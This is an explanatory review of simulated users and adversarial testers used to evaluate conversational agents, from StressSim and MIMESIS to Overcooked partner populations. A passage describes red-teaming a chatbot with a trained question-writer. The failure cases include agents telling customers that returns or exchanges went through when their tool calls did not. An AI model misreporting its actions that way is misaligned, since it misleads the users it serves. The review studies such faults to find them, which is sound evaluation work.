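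Phan and colleagues report better results for specialised models on τ-bench. They trained their simulated user, MIMESIS, partly on 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it in 13 kinds of difficult behaviour, such as adding requirements after the agent has made progress. MIMESIS writes a private thought before each message. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded 82% to 84% of the time with leading general-purpose models as the customer. With the models trained to simulate users, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the 63.6% they report with human customers.

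Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% success rate with human users and GPT-5.2 as the agent, which suggests that Phan and colleagues reused their figure. If so, the comparison is between GPT-5.2 with people and GPT-5.5 with simulated users. GPT-5.5 may succeed more than 63.6% of the time with people. In that case, the general-purpose models would be more accurate than they appear, and the specialised models that matched 63.6% would underestimate the agent's success rate.

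### Training assistants with better simulated users

In Schatzmann and Young's 2009 experiment, training with the less accurate of two simulated users produced the better dialogue manager. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with language models in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a model prompted to role-play a user, and another was the same model after training on the user messages in WildChat.

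The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose one, and continued from there. The table also gives the assistants' scores with the two simulated users, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the trained user | People prefer it to the original assistant |
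|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on WildChat | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points but made no measurable difference to people. In a direct comparison, people preferred the assistant in the last row to the one above it 57.3% of the time. Testing only with the role-playing user would have shown almost no difference between these two assistants, just as testing with the bigram user of 2005 failed to distinguish a weak policy from better ones.

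Language models scored the assistants on a separate set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat users. The assistant trained with a persona-based simulated user beat the original assistant 61.3% of the time, and the one trained with the simulated WildChat user beat it 68.4% of the time. Using a larger model for the persona-based user brought no clear improvement, while using a larger one for the WildChat user raised the figure to 75.0%. The advantage of training with the WildChat user was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and programming, where the result depends more on solving the problem than on understanding the user.

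The experiment with people covers only writing tasks, done without tools by assistants with 3 billion parameters. It is good evidence that simulated users that imitate real ones help an assistant learn to work with people, but weak evidence that they would help in customer service, where the simulated user would also have to keep to a detailed task.

Phan and colleagues trained agents for a wider range of tasks, using either MIMESIS or GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, then tested them in eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 points compared with 26.1. Some of the nine were general-purpose models and others were trained to imitate users, so the gain doesn't depend on one type of simulated user. But no people took part in these tests, and Suh and colleagues' results with their role-playing user show that a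 much larger gain in simulation can disappear when the users are people.

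## Testers trained to make the agent fail

A simulated user trained to imitate people mostly behaves like the most common customers in its training data. A developer looking for faults is more interested in unusual customers, and can train a program to search for them by rewarding it when the agent fails.

The search runs in a loop. The tester proposes a behavior for the simulated user, such as giving only one detail at a time. The agent then holds a conversation with that user, and a scorer measures how badly it went. The tester uses the score to choose its next proposal. With reinforcement learning, each round changes the model that plays the user. A search that needs less compute leaves the model unchanged and rewrites its prompt, keeping the versions on which the agent did worst.

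### Early versions: aircraft and chatbots

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used such a loop to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. The tester controlled the random events in a flight simulator and tried to cause a near mid-air collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

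A tester that may do anything can nearly always cause a failure. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore looked for the most probable series of events that ends in a failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to } s_T\in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the random event at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, and $E$ is the set of states that count as a failure. At each step, the tester's reward is the logarithm of the event's probability. At the end, it gets a bonus for a collision, or a penalty equal to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. Before the bonus, the total reward is −6.9 for a collision that takes three events with a probability of 0.1 each, and −9.2 for one that takes two events with a probability of 0.01 each,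 so the more likely collision gets the higher reward.

The team also ran two simulators side by side and rewarded failures that occurred with ACAS X but not with the older system it was meant to replace. A developer could use the same method to find conversations that a new version of an agent handles worse than the old one does.

A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the system is safe. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review that traces the method's spread to self-driving cars and language models, points out that stress testing may not cover every scenario and so can't guarantee performance.

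In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write questions that draw harmful replies from a chatbot. The reward came from a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. A tester trained this way can end up repeating a few questions. If one question works 60% of the time, asking a different one that works 40% of the time lowers the tester's reward, even if it would expose a second fault.

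Perez and colleagues penalised the tester for moving too far from the original language model, which limits how narrow and strange its questions can become, and they analysed how varied the questions were. Another remedy is a diversity reward, a bonus for questions that differ from earlier ones. If the bonus measures only differences in wording, the tester may earn it by rewording the same question.

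### Keeping the goal and staying plausible

Lee and colleagues had a probability for every event in the simulator. Nobody has one for every message a customer might send, so testers for conversational agents usually follow rules about which users are acceptable. The objective becomes

$$\max_{b}\ \Pr(\text{agent fails}\mid g,b)\quad\text{subject to } K(g,b)=1 \text{ and } L(b)=1$$

where $g$ is the user goal and $b$ is a way of behaving. $K$ is 1 if the user keeps the original goal and gives the agent the information it needs. $L$ is 1 if a real person might plausibly behave this way.

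Without the condition on the goal, the tester can change the task. Sophia Silva, the τ²-bench customer who pays only with certificates, might offer a credit card instead. The agent charges the card, the database doesn't match the expected one, and the run counts as a failure even though the agent did as she asked. She could also make the agent fail by never saying where she wants to fly.

Without the plausibility condition, Silva could want the right flight but spell out her destination one letter per message, or contradict herself in every other message. The agent might well fail, but no real customer would write like that.

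### Searching for the hardest valid customer

*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, October 2026) introduces StressSim, a tester built around these two conditions. Its simulated user has three parts, all run by the small model GPT-5.4 nano. A tracker lists the parts of the user's goal and marks which are complete, a planner decides what the user should do next, and a writer turns the plan into a message. The search changes only the planner's instructions and starts afresh for every task.

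A language model drafts several sets of instructions, and each one plays the customer in a conversation with the agent. The model then reads what happened in the best conversations and proposes changes, such as having the customer reveal a detail later. The loop runs four times and uses 20 conversations per task. Each conversation gets the score

$$R=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}S_j-\beta\,(1-C)$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed part $j$ of the task, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation was valid. To be valid, the customer has to give all the necessary information. She also has to seem natural and consistent, avoid excessive repetition, let the conversation progress, and genuinely pursue the goal. Language models judge all of this.

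The penalty $\beta$ is 5. A valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one between −6 and −5, so the tester always scores lower if it cheats. If $\beta$ were 0.5, an invalid conversation in which the agent completed nothing would score −0.5, higher than the −0.8 for a valid one in which the agent completed 80% of the task.

After the search, Sharma and colleagues collected five valid conversations for each of 50 τ-bench retail tasks. The table gives the agents' success rates in a single run and their pass^4, the estimated chance that four runs of the same task all succeed.

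| Agent | One run, ordinary simulated customer | One run, StressSim | Four runs, ordinary simulated customer | Four runs, StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8% | 24.0% | 7.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55.2% | 27.2% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.8% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0% | 33.2% | 29.6% | 11.2% |

The paper's abstract emphasises the four-run figures, which fell by 69% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In single runs, the same two agents succeeded about a third less often. Both results are correct, but a company that wants to know how often its agent would fail difficult customers needs the single-run figure. On the airline tasks, single-run success fell by 9 percentage points for Gemini and 6 for Kimi. It didn't fall for GPT-5.4 nano, which already succeeded less than 10% of the time.

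StressSim produced valid conversations more reliably than most of the hand-written difficult users that Sharma and colleagues tried. In the retail tasks with GPT-5.4 nano as the agent, a hand-written emotional customer produced a valid conversation on the first attempt in only 46% of tasks, compared with 90% for StressSim. But StressSim's search didn't always find the hardest user. In MultiWOZ, a collection of restaurant, hotel and train bookings, a hand-written user who asks for unavailable services reduced Gemini's four-run score from 91.6% to 16.0%, while StressSim reduced it only to 62.0%. The hand-written user was valid on the first attempt in 98% of these tasks, so rule-breaking doesn't explain the larger drop.

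The difficult behaviours were also specific to the agent. Instructions found by testing GPT-5.4 nano reduced Gemini's four-run score from 32.0% to 18.4% but had little effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, and instructions found by testing Gemini had no effect on Sol. A search on Sol itself was nearly as damaging to Sol as the search on Gemini had been to Gemini. A developer can't find the difficult customers once and reuse them for every later agent, because a good score might just mean that the new agent has different weaknesses. To compare two agents, she has to run a separate search on each, with the same number of conversations. The number matters because a longer search can lower the results further. Doubling Gemini's search to 40 conversations per task left the four-run score at 10% but reduced the chance of at least one success in four from 66.8% to 56.8%.

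### A driver with five strategies

A tester can also adapt to the agent without being trained. In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (September 2026), Negi, Sorokin and colleagues tested a car maker's prototype assistant running on six different language models. A simulated driver typed requests for routes, restaurants, music and vehicle settings.

The researchers wrote five strategies for the driver, each aimed at one kind of failure. For instance, the driver might change the subject and return to it later, to see whether the assistant had forgotten the earlier request, or ask for a journey with at least three stops and little time. After every reply, a language model checked for failures. Once a strategy had caused its target failure, the tester dropped it for the rest of the conversation and tried another. This prevents the tester from exposing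 the same weakness repeatedly, which is also the purpose of a diversity reward.

At the end, the conversation received marks in a further set of judgements for following instructions, handling context, planning and safety. The overall score was the average of these four marks and the share of the driver's requests that the assistant completed, all on a scale from 0 to 1. A conversation failed if it scored below 0.75.

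With an unguided driver, 19.2% of 5,655 conversations failed, compared with 82.7% of 2,895 when the driver used the strategies. Some problems increased much more than others. The judge reported poor planning in 0.6% of the unguided conversations and 62.3% of the guided ones, while missed constraints rose from 44.4% to 88.4%.

The failure rate therefore rose more than fourfold, but guided conversations took longer. In the same total running time, the guided driver found 2,394 distinct failing conversations, 2.2 times as many as the unguided driver's 1,084. When Negi and colleagues grouped the failures by similarity, the unguided driver had reached 99.0% of the groups and the guided one 96.9%. The groups were very broad, with between two and five per model on average, so they might hide real differences. Still, this measure provides no evidence that the strategies found kinds of failure that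 ordinary simulation would have missed.

The two drivers differed in more than their strategies. The guided driver was either polite or impatient and had up to eight or ten turns, while the unguided one was neutral and had at most eight. More importantly, the guided driver could make the task itself harder. In the paper's introductory example, a driver asks for a route without toll roads, then adds more wishes until the assistant has nine things to do. Such a test is useful because people do change their plans in the car. But unlike StressSim, the framework doesn't require the user to keep the original goal, so the rise from 19.2% to 82.7% partly reflects harder requests.

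### Would real users cause these failures?

Neither study compared its difficult simulated users with records of real ones. Negi and colleagues had 12 people score 37 conversations, and the automatic judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the judge's scores for the assistant, but it doesn't show that the simulated driver is realistic.

Sharma and colleagues checked the customer's behaviour. Two people applied the same validity rules as the automatic judge to 100 conversations. The judge's agreement with them was 0.68 for one and 0.84 for the other, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.34 and 0.74, on whether the customer had given all the necessary information. The judge tended to be too strict on this rule, which would make the tester discard some usable conversations but is unlikely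 to add false failures.

These reviewers judged whether a customer seemed plausible, though, and Ai and Litman's experiment with simulated pupils showed that such impressions can be unreliable. A customer who is plausible may also be extremely rare.

Sharma and colleagues publish three conversations as representative failures, and the three differ considerably. In one, Mei Davis wants to return a broken office chair, then decides to exchange it. She picks a black leather replacement and confirms it. The agent tells her the exchange has gone through, but its tool call exchanges the chair for an identical one. Some of what she says is odd. She introduces her choice with the words "chef's knife ready", perhaps because the writer receives only the planner's latest plan and not the conversation. But the agent had the right item number and her explicit consent, so the error was the agent's, and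 a more sensible customer could run into it too.

In another, a customer asks to return a kettle and a keyboard. The agent, based on Kimi K2.6, says it has submitted the return, but it never called the tool that does so. This is a serious fault, and an ordinary request triggered it. The customer then asks for the return label in at least four messages in a row, although the agent has explained that it will come by email. If the failure had depended on those messages, it would be much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave with real customers.

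The third case is harder to blame on the agent. A customer books a restaurant for Sunday, then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" She means a train but hasn't mentioned one. The agent, based on GPT-5.4 nano, moves the restaurant booking to Monday at 17:00. It should have asked what she meant before changing a confirmed booking, but her question would confuse many people.

A developer can remove the strange parts of such a case and run it again. If a calm customer asks once and the agent still reports returns it never made, she has found a fault that real customers can encounter. If the agent fails only with the strange wording, she can look for similar messages in her own records before deciding whether to spend time on the failure.

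### From a test failure rate to a rate in use

Even if every failure the tester finds could happen with a real customer, the agent's failure rate in these tests wouldn't match its rate in real use, because the tester is trained to create situations the agent handles badly.

*Importance weighting* can correct the failure rate measured in the test if the developer knows how common each behaviour is in use and in the test. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of real sessions, but the tester produces it in 50% of test sessions. The agent fails in 40% of the sessions with this behaviour and never fails in the others, so its failure rate in the test is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The behaviour is 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each test session with it gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The corrected failure rate is 20% × 0.002 = 0.04%, or 4 sessions in 10,000.

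The general formula for $n$ test sessions is

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the agent failed in session $x_i$ and 0 if not, $P(x_i)$ is the probability of that session in use, and $Q(x_i)$ is its probability in the test. The estimate is right on average only if the tester sometimes produces every kind of session in which the agent can fail. A failure that occurs only with patient, cooperative customers stays invisible if the tester never plays one, and no weight can bring it back.

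*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used this formula to test self-driving cars. Crashes are so rare that testing in ordinary simulated traffic is very slow. The car crashed about 37 times in 234 million simulated drives of 400 metres, a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. The researchers then trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves, such as cutting in, and the rate rose to 3.21 × 10⁻³, about 20,000 times as high. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the one from ordinary traffic. Reaching a set level of precision took about 91,000 drives on average, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic.

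They also tested a real car on two tracks, with virtual traffic added around it. The crash-rate estimates reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, while they calculated that ordinary traffic would require more than 20 million. These results show that the weighting works when the probabilities are known. But the ordinary traffic was also simulated, so the car's crash rate on public roads could be different.

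The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of all its moves:

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\prod_{k}\frac{P(u_k\mid s_k)}{Q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

where $u_k$ is what the surrounding cars do at step $k$ and $s_k$ is the traffic situation. If the tester changed every car's behaviour at every step, this product would vary enormously from drive to drive, and a few drives with huge weights could dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues avoided this by letting the other cars drive normally nearly all the time. One selected car could make a dangerous move at a critical moment, and everywhere else the ratio was 1.

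### Why the weights are hard to know for conversation

Researchers can estimate $P$ for driving by counting what drivers do. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) reduced highway driving to 33 possible moves: left and right lane changes, and 31 levels of acceleration or braking. They used more than 186 million data points recorded in real cars to work out how often drivers made each move at a given speed and distance from the cars around them.

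Customers can write any message, not just one of 33. Most messages longer than a few words occur only once in a company's records, so counting them doesn't give a useful probability for the next one. A language model trained on real users' messages can estimate a probability for any message, but small errors in its estimates multiply over a conversation. If the estimate for each message in a ten-message conversation is 1.5 times too high, the conversation's weight is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times too high.

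A further problem with StressSim is that its search has no known probability $Q$ of producing a given customer, because it keeps only the most difficult instructions it finds for each task. Recording how often the final customer says something wouldn't account for the customers the search rejected.

A developer can instead weight broad types of behaviour. She might count how many real customers switch from a return to an exchange partway through, and measure how often the agent fails with such customers. The example above uses this calculation, and the result depends heavily on the share of customers who switch. If that share could be from 0.01% to 1%, the failure rate in use could be from 0.004% to 0.4%. A new product has no records from which to estimate the share.

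The 40% can also be wrong. A tester that searches for failures produces customers who change their minds at the worst moment and in the most confusing words, so the agent may fail with 40% of them but only 5% of real customers in the same category. The developer can use this kind of tester to find the types of behaviour, but to measure how often the agent fails within each type, she needs a fresh set of conversations that the tester did not select for difficulty.

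## Populations of testers, scripted and learned

A search for failures finds a few simulated customers whom an agent handles badly, but in use the agent will meet thousands of different customers. To test for that, a developer needs a *tester population*, a set of different counterparts in stated proportions. Some may follow scripts, while others may have learned their behaviour. Facebook combined both kinds in WW, its simulated community of bots.

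### A trained scammer and scripted victims

To simulate a scam, Ahlgren and colleagues used at least two bots, a scammer and a possible victim. They trained the scammer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finding suitable targets. The victim bots followed rules that imitated likely victims' behavior. Both kinds of bot acted through Facebook's production code, but a layer of software called the *mechanism* controlled what each could see and do. Engineers could change this layer to try out a restriction, such as hiding likely victims from scammers, without changing the platform. They wanted restrictions that made the scammer's search harder with little or no noticeable effect on normal users. Ahlgren and colleagues kept the details secret and gave no figures for how well the restrictions worked.

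Unlike a traditional test, a trained bot doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps. Suppose a scripted scammer looks up a stranger, sends a friend request and then asks for money. If Facebook blocks the friend request, the script stops at its second step and the defence appears to work. A trained scammer may learn to approach the stranger through a shared group instead. Stopping a scammer that can keep learning is therefore better evidence of a sound defence than stopping the script. However, an engineer can read the script and know exactly what it tested.

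A community of bots can also expose faults that a single test user can't. Ahlgren and colleagues attributed up to 25% of the most damaging bugs in Facebook's products to interactions between users. Ordinary whole-system tests usually keep test users apart because contact between them makes results less repeatable.

### Test users with a history

Real users also differ in what they have already done. Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations*, measured how much this matters when testing apps. An automatic tester called Sapienz tapped and scrolled through each app, looking for crashes. It logged in either as new users with empty accounts or as test users who had already posted, commented and messaged one another in WW. Each of these test users had a persona that set how often it used each feature. Engineers chose the mix of personas,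 for example 10% who often listed items for sale and 90% who mostly did other things.

Sapienz tested ten successive builds of each app. Overall, the users with a history reached 38% more of the markers that Meta places in its code to measure coverage and exposed 115% more crashes.

| App | Crashes with new users | Crashes with users who have a history | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Android | 120 | 386 | 222% |
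| Facebook, iOS | 24 | 31 | 29% |
| Messenger, Android | 50 | 63 | 26% |
| Messenger, iOS | 43 | 52 | 21% |
| Instagram, Android | 23 | 28 | 22% |
| All five | 260 | 560 | 115% |

One app accounts for 266 of the 300 extra crashes. The increase across the other four was 24%, which is probably a better guide to what another company could expect. The net increase in markers reached was 34%, slightly below the 38% given. The 38% matches the 1,313 markers that only users with a history reached, divided by the 3,426 that new users reached, without subtracting the 161 that only new users reached.

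Some of those 161 were in code that runs only when somebody joins. Others were in settings pages deep inside the app, which Sapienz found more easily when the account was empty and there was little else to tap. Over ten builds, the new users exposed no crash that the others missed, but on a single build they exposed an average of 18 such crashes. A population of only experienced users would therefore have weaknesses too.

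Test users also become less useful with repeated testing. Once Sapienz has opened all of a test user's messages, for example, there are no unread ones left to test with. Meta therefore retires each test user after a set number of runs.

Alshahwan and colleagues tested ordinary software, not AI agents. A customer-service agent may also behave differently when an account contains three similar chairs and a half-finished return, but their Meta study doesn't measure how much.

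### Agents that practise only with themselves

Research on games provides evidence about learned agents and learned partners. In *self-play*, an agent learns a game by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This has worked very well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why it may work less well when the players have to cooperate.

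If an agent expects its opponent to play perfectly, a mistake by the opponent can only help. In one example, the agent makes the move that guarantees it 3 points, and its human opponent's mistake gives it 7. In a cooperative game, the same expectation is harmful. The agent makes the move that would earn both players 8 points if its human partner played perfectly, but the partner chooses differently and they get 1.

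Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about working in a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it in a dish, and both get 20 points. The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, split the recordings in half, and trained one imitation of a human player on each half. They used the first as a training partner for one of the agents and the second only for testing.

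Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the second human model. The agent trained with the first human model did better with the second than they did. When 60 people replaced the model as partners, this agent beat the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

The self-play agents had learned habits that suited only a partner with the same habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they relied on everyone walking in one direction, and they kept colliding with a person coming the other way until the person moved. In another kitchen, an agent used only one of the two pots, so it waited for soup from that pot while the person filled the other.

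Training with a human model helped agents less when they were paired with people than when they were paired with a simulated partner. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, while the human model couldn't adapt. A fixed simulated partner can therefore exaggerate a weakness that people would compensate for.

The researchers also tested a program that planned its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when it had access to the human model it was playing with, but got stuck in loops when it planned for one human model and played with another. Both models came from recordings of the same game in the same kitchens, so even a small difference between testers can matter to an agent that relies on one of them.

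### Partners with different skills

Collecting recordings of people is expensive. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) instead trained an agent with a varied population of artificial partners, a method they call *fictitious co-play*.

The researchers first trained 32 partners by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because the partners trained separately, they could settle on different habits, such as passing another player on the left or the right. The researchers saved three versions of each partner: one before training, one when it had reached half its final score, and one at the end. They then trained the agent with all 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the agent had to adapt to them.

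To find out how much variation in partners' skill mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another agent with only the final versions of its training partners. They tested both agents with partners that neither had met in training and counted the soups each pair delivered per game.

| Partner in the test | Agent trained with all three skill levels | Agent trained with skilled partners only |
|---|---|---|
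| Model of a human player | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Agents with no training | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding partners with different types of neural network brought no further improvement. In a study with 114 people, the agent trained by fictitious co-play delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human behavior, and participants preferred it as a partner. Including less skilled versions of the training partners again made a large difference.

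A population of 32 partners can still lack variety. Strouse and colleagues also had 32 agents learn together in random pairs, and this produced a worse partner for people. Agents that earn a shared reward by coordinating have a reason to become alike. If a developer trains many simulated customers alongside one agent, the customers could also become alike.

Independent training doesn't guarantee enough variety either, because partners can differ in how they pursue a goal while all sharing the same one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen in which tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, so every partner trained to maximise the score makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still collect only tomatoes, and an agent trained by fictitious co-play then spoils the person's soup.

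Later work has varied the kitchens as well as the partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) compares a method that does both with fictitious co-play and four others in a study with 73 people, and reports that it coordinates best. All these studies used Overcooked, so they don't establish how large a population an agent would need for work that involves language. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large population.

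### Scoring an agent among strangers

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind and Google, scores agents on how they perform with unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained groups of *background players* and reserved them for testing. The agents under test may practise in the same game world beforehand, but never with these players. One game world can supply many tests, because a new set of background players changes what an agent must deal with. The first version had more than 80 such tests, and the second has 50 game worlds and over 256 tests, according to *marl-jax* (2023).

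If a game has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are under test, the score is

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R_i]$ is the average reward of player $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if that player is under test and 0 if it is a background player. Background players affect the score only through what they do to the others.

Melting Pot includes tests in which the agents under test are a minority of the players, a majority, or all copies of the same agent. These proportions can change how well an agent scores. In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning it earns nothing. An agent that only picks berries could score well as one of two newcomers among six background players who clean, but it would do badly if all eight players were copies of it, because nobody would clean the river.

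The score wouldn't show that the berry picker lives off the others' work. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background players' rewards with and without the new agents. A company could do the same with a shopping agent to check whether its customers' savings come at the expense of other customers.

Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward often coped less well with strangers than agents trained to maximise their own. Measuring only the training group's performance would not have shown this. Their games involve movement and simple actions, without language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a later contest that put language-model agents into situations where the participants' interests partly conflict.

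### A grid of agents and testers

A developer can run each of several agents with each of several testers and arrange the results in a grid. Shi and colleagues did this with six dialogue systems and six simulated users. In the hypothetical grid below, the first tester was trained alongside agent A, and neither agent was trained with the other three testers.

| | Tester trained with A | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 | Average of all four | Average of testers 1 to 3 |
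|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 96% | 62% | 70% | 60% | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Agent B | 66% | 74% | 70% | 72% | 70.5% | 72.0% |

Agent A wins if the developer averages all four results, but only because one tester has learned A's habits. It might always give its details in the order A asks for them. Among testers that are new to both agents, B leads by 8 points. A tester trained to make A fail would create the opposite bias, since it would have learned only A's weaknesses. The developer should keep either tester's result as information about A but leave it out of the comparison.

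Testers 1 to 3 are *held out*, meaning nobody uses them to train the agents. They are less useful if they closely resemble the training testers. For example, two simulated customers that run on the same language model may both volunteer every detail even if their prompts differ. A held-out tester also loses its value if the developer keeps changing the agent until the agent's score with that tester improves. Reserving a few testers for the final comparison avoids this.

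The grid contains more information than its averages. If one agent does badly with a single tester and the other agents do well with it, that agent probably has a specific weakness. If every agent does badly with a tester, the tester may be difficult or broken, and an engineer should read some of its conversations.

To turn a row into one score, the developer must choose how much each tester counts. Even with equal weights, adding a near-copy of tester 2 would make that kind of behaviour count twice. This matters in practice because Mehri and colleagues found that many simulated users resemble one another more than they resemble people.

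The number of testers also limits how precise the score can be. Suppose a developer draws testers at random from a large population, and an agent's true success rate averages 70% but varies between testers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 4 testers and 250 conversations each, the standard error of the average is about 5.2 points. With 100 testers and 10 conversations each, it is about 1.7 points. Both tests use 1,000 conversations. Running more conversations with the same four testers would barely reduce the first test's error, because most of it comes from having drawn so few testers.

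### Representing real users or covering rare ones

A population of simulated users can have the same demographic mix as real people. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) draws each persona's age, education, occupation and other characteristics from census data, so that combinations of them are as common as in the real population. A language model then fills in the details. But a company's customers may differ from the general population, and someone's age and occupation aren't enough for the model to predict how that person complains about a late parcel.

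Other researchers try to cover as many kinds of people as possible. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for better ways of generating personas, selecting for diversity. The resulting populations included rare combinations of traits that are useful for finding faults and hard to get from an ordinary prompt.

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, tried to cover the range of real users without inventing implausible ones. In their method, Persona Policies, which Kantharuban and Mueller later tested, a language model repeatedly edits a program that writes personas. Each version of the program produces up to ten personas for a task, and simulated customers with those personas talk to an agent. The researchers describe each conversation by 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the customer objects,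 and compare these with numbers from real conversations.

Part of a version's score depends on how human a trained judge considers its customers. The other part depends on the distance between the simulated customers $F$ and the real ones $H$:

$$d(F,H)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\min_{f\in F}\lVert h-f\rVert+\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\min_{h\in H}\lVert f-h\rVert$$

The first half is large if some real customers have no similar simulated customer, and the second is large if some simulated customers resemble no real one. Suppose four real customers average 2, 10, 12 and 40 words per message. Two simulated customers that average 11 and 12 words give 9.5 for the first half, because neither is close to the real customers at 2 and 40, and 0.5 for the second, because both are realistic. Four simulated customers that average 2, 12, 40 and 90 words give 0.5 for the first half, because every real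 customer has a close match, and 12.5 for the second, because no real customer averages close to 90 words.

On τ²-bench's retail tasks, the coverage score, which is 1 when the distance is zero, rose from 0.05 with the usual simulated customer to 0.60 with the final program. Groups of real people scored 0.61, but they had three members per task while the program had ten attempts, and having more attempts makes coverage easier. The simulated customers' range of behaviour overlapped with real customers' by an average of 79% across the 19 measurements, compared with 56% before. The overlap is calculated for one measurement at a time, so it could miss an unusual combination, such as a customer who is both brief and very polite.

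The distance also ignores proportions. In the example above, suppose seven of ten personas write 2 words and the others write 10, 12 and 40. The distance would be zero, although only a quarter of the real customers write as little as 2 words. An agent's average success with these ten personas would mostly reflect how it handles very brief customers. This may partly explain why Kantharuban and Mueller found that Persona Policies predicted an agent's success rate less accurately than a plain prompt did, though they were comparing it with their own method.

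Kantharuban and Mueller also measured realism and coverage separately, on 5,284 casual conversations with people from varied backgrounds. Of the conversations their method generated, 81% had a close match among the real ones, compared with 67% for the next best method. But only 69% of the real conversations had a close match among those it generated, while two models trained to imitate users reached 78% and 80%. A developer estimating a success rate may prefer Kantharuban and Mueller's method because it produces fewer unrealistic users. A developer looking for faults may prefer the trained models, since a false alarm only takes an engineer some time to check, while a fault can go undetected if the kind of user who would trigger it is missing.

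A varied population may also be useful for training. Chopra and colleagues trained one copy of an agent on conversations with the usual simulated customers and another on a mixture that included their personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the copy trained on the mixture succeeded in 36.4% and the other in 29.5%. With so few chats, the seven-point difference could easily be chance, although it looked larger when the researchers compared the agents within the same tasks. The copy trained on the mixture also took fewer actions that the participants didn't want, 10.2% against 18.6%.

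A developer can test rare types of customer as often as common ones, then weight the results by each type's real share, as in the example of the missing order numbers. Reporting the lowest result for any type alongside the weighted average keeps the average from hiding a serious weakness with a small group.

### When the testers keep learning

Ahlgren and colleagues proposed an "arms race" in which the platform and its attackers improve together. Engineers would search for restrictions that stop the scammers while the scammers learned to get around them. A developer could do the same with an agent and a population of simulated customers that look for its failures, but could no longer compare one month's score with the next.

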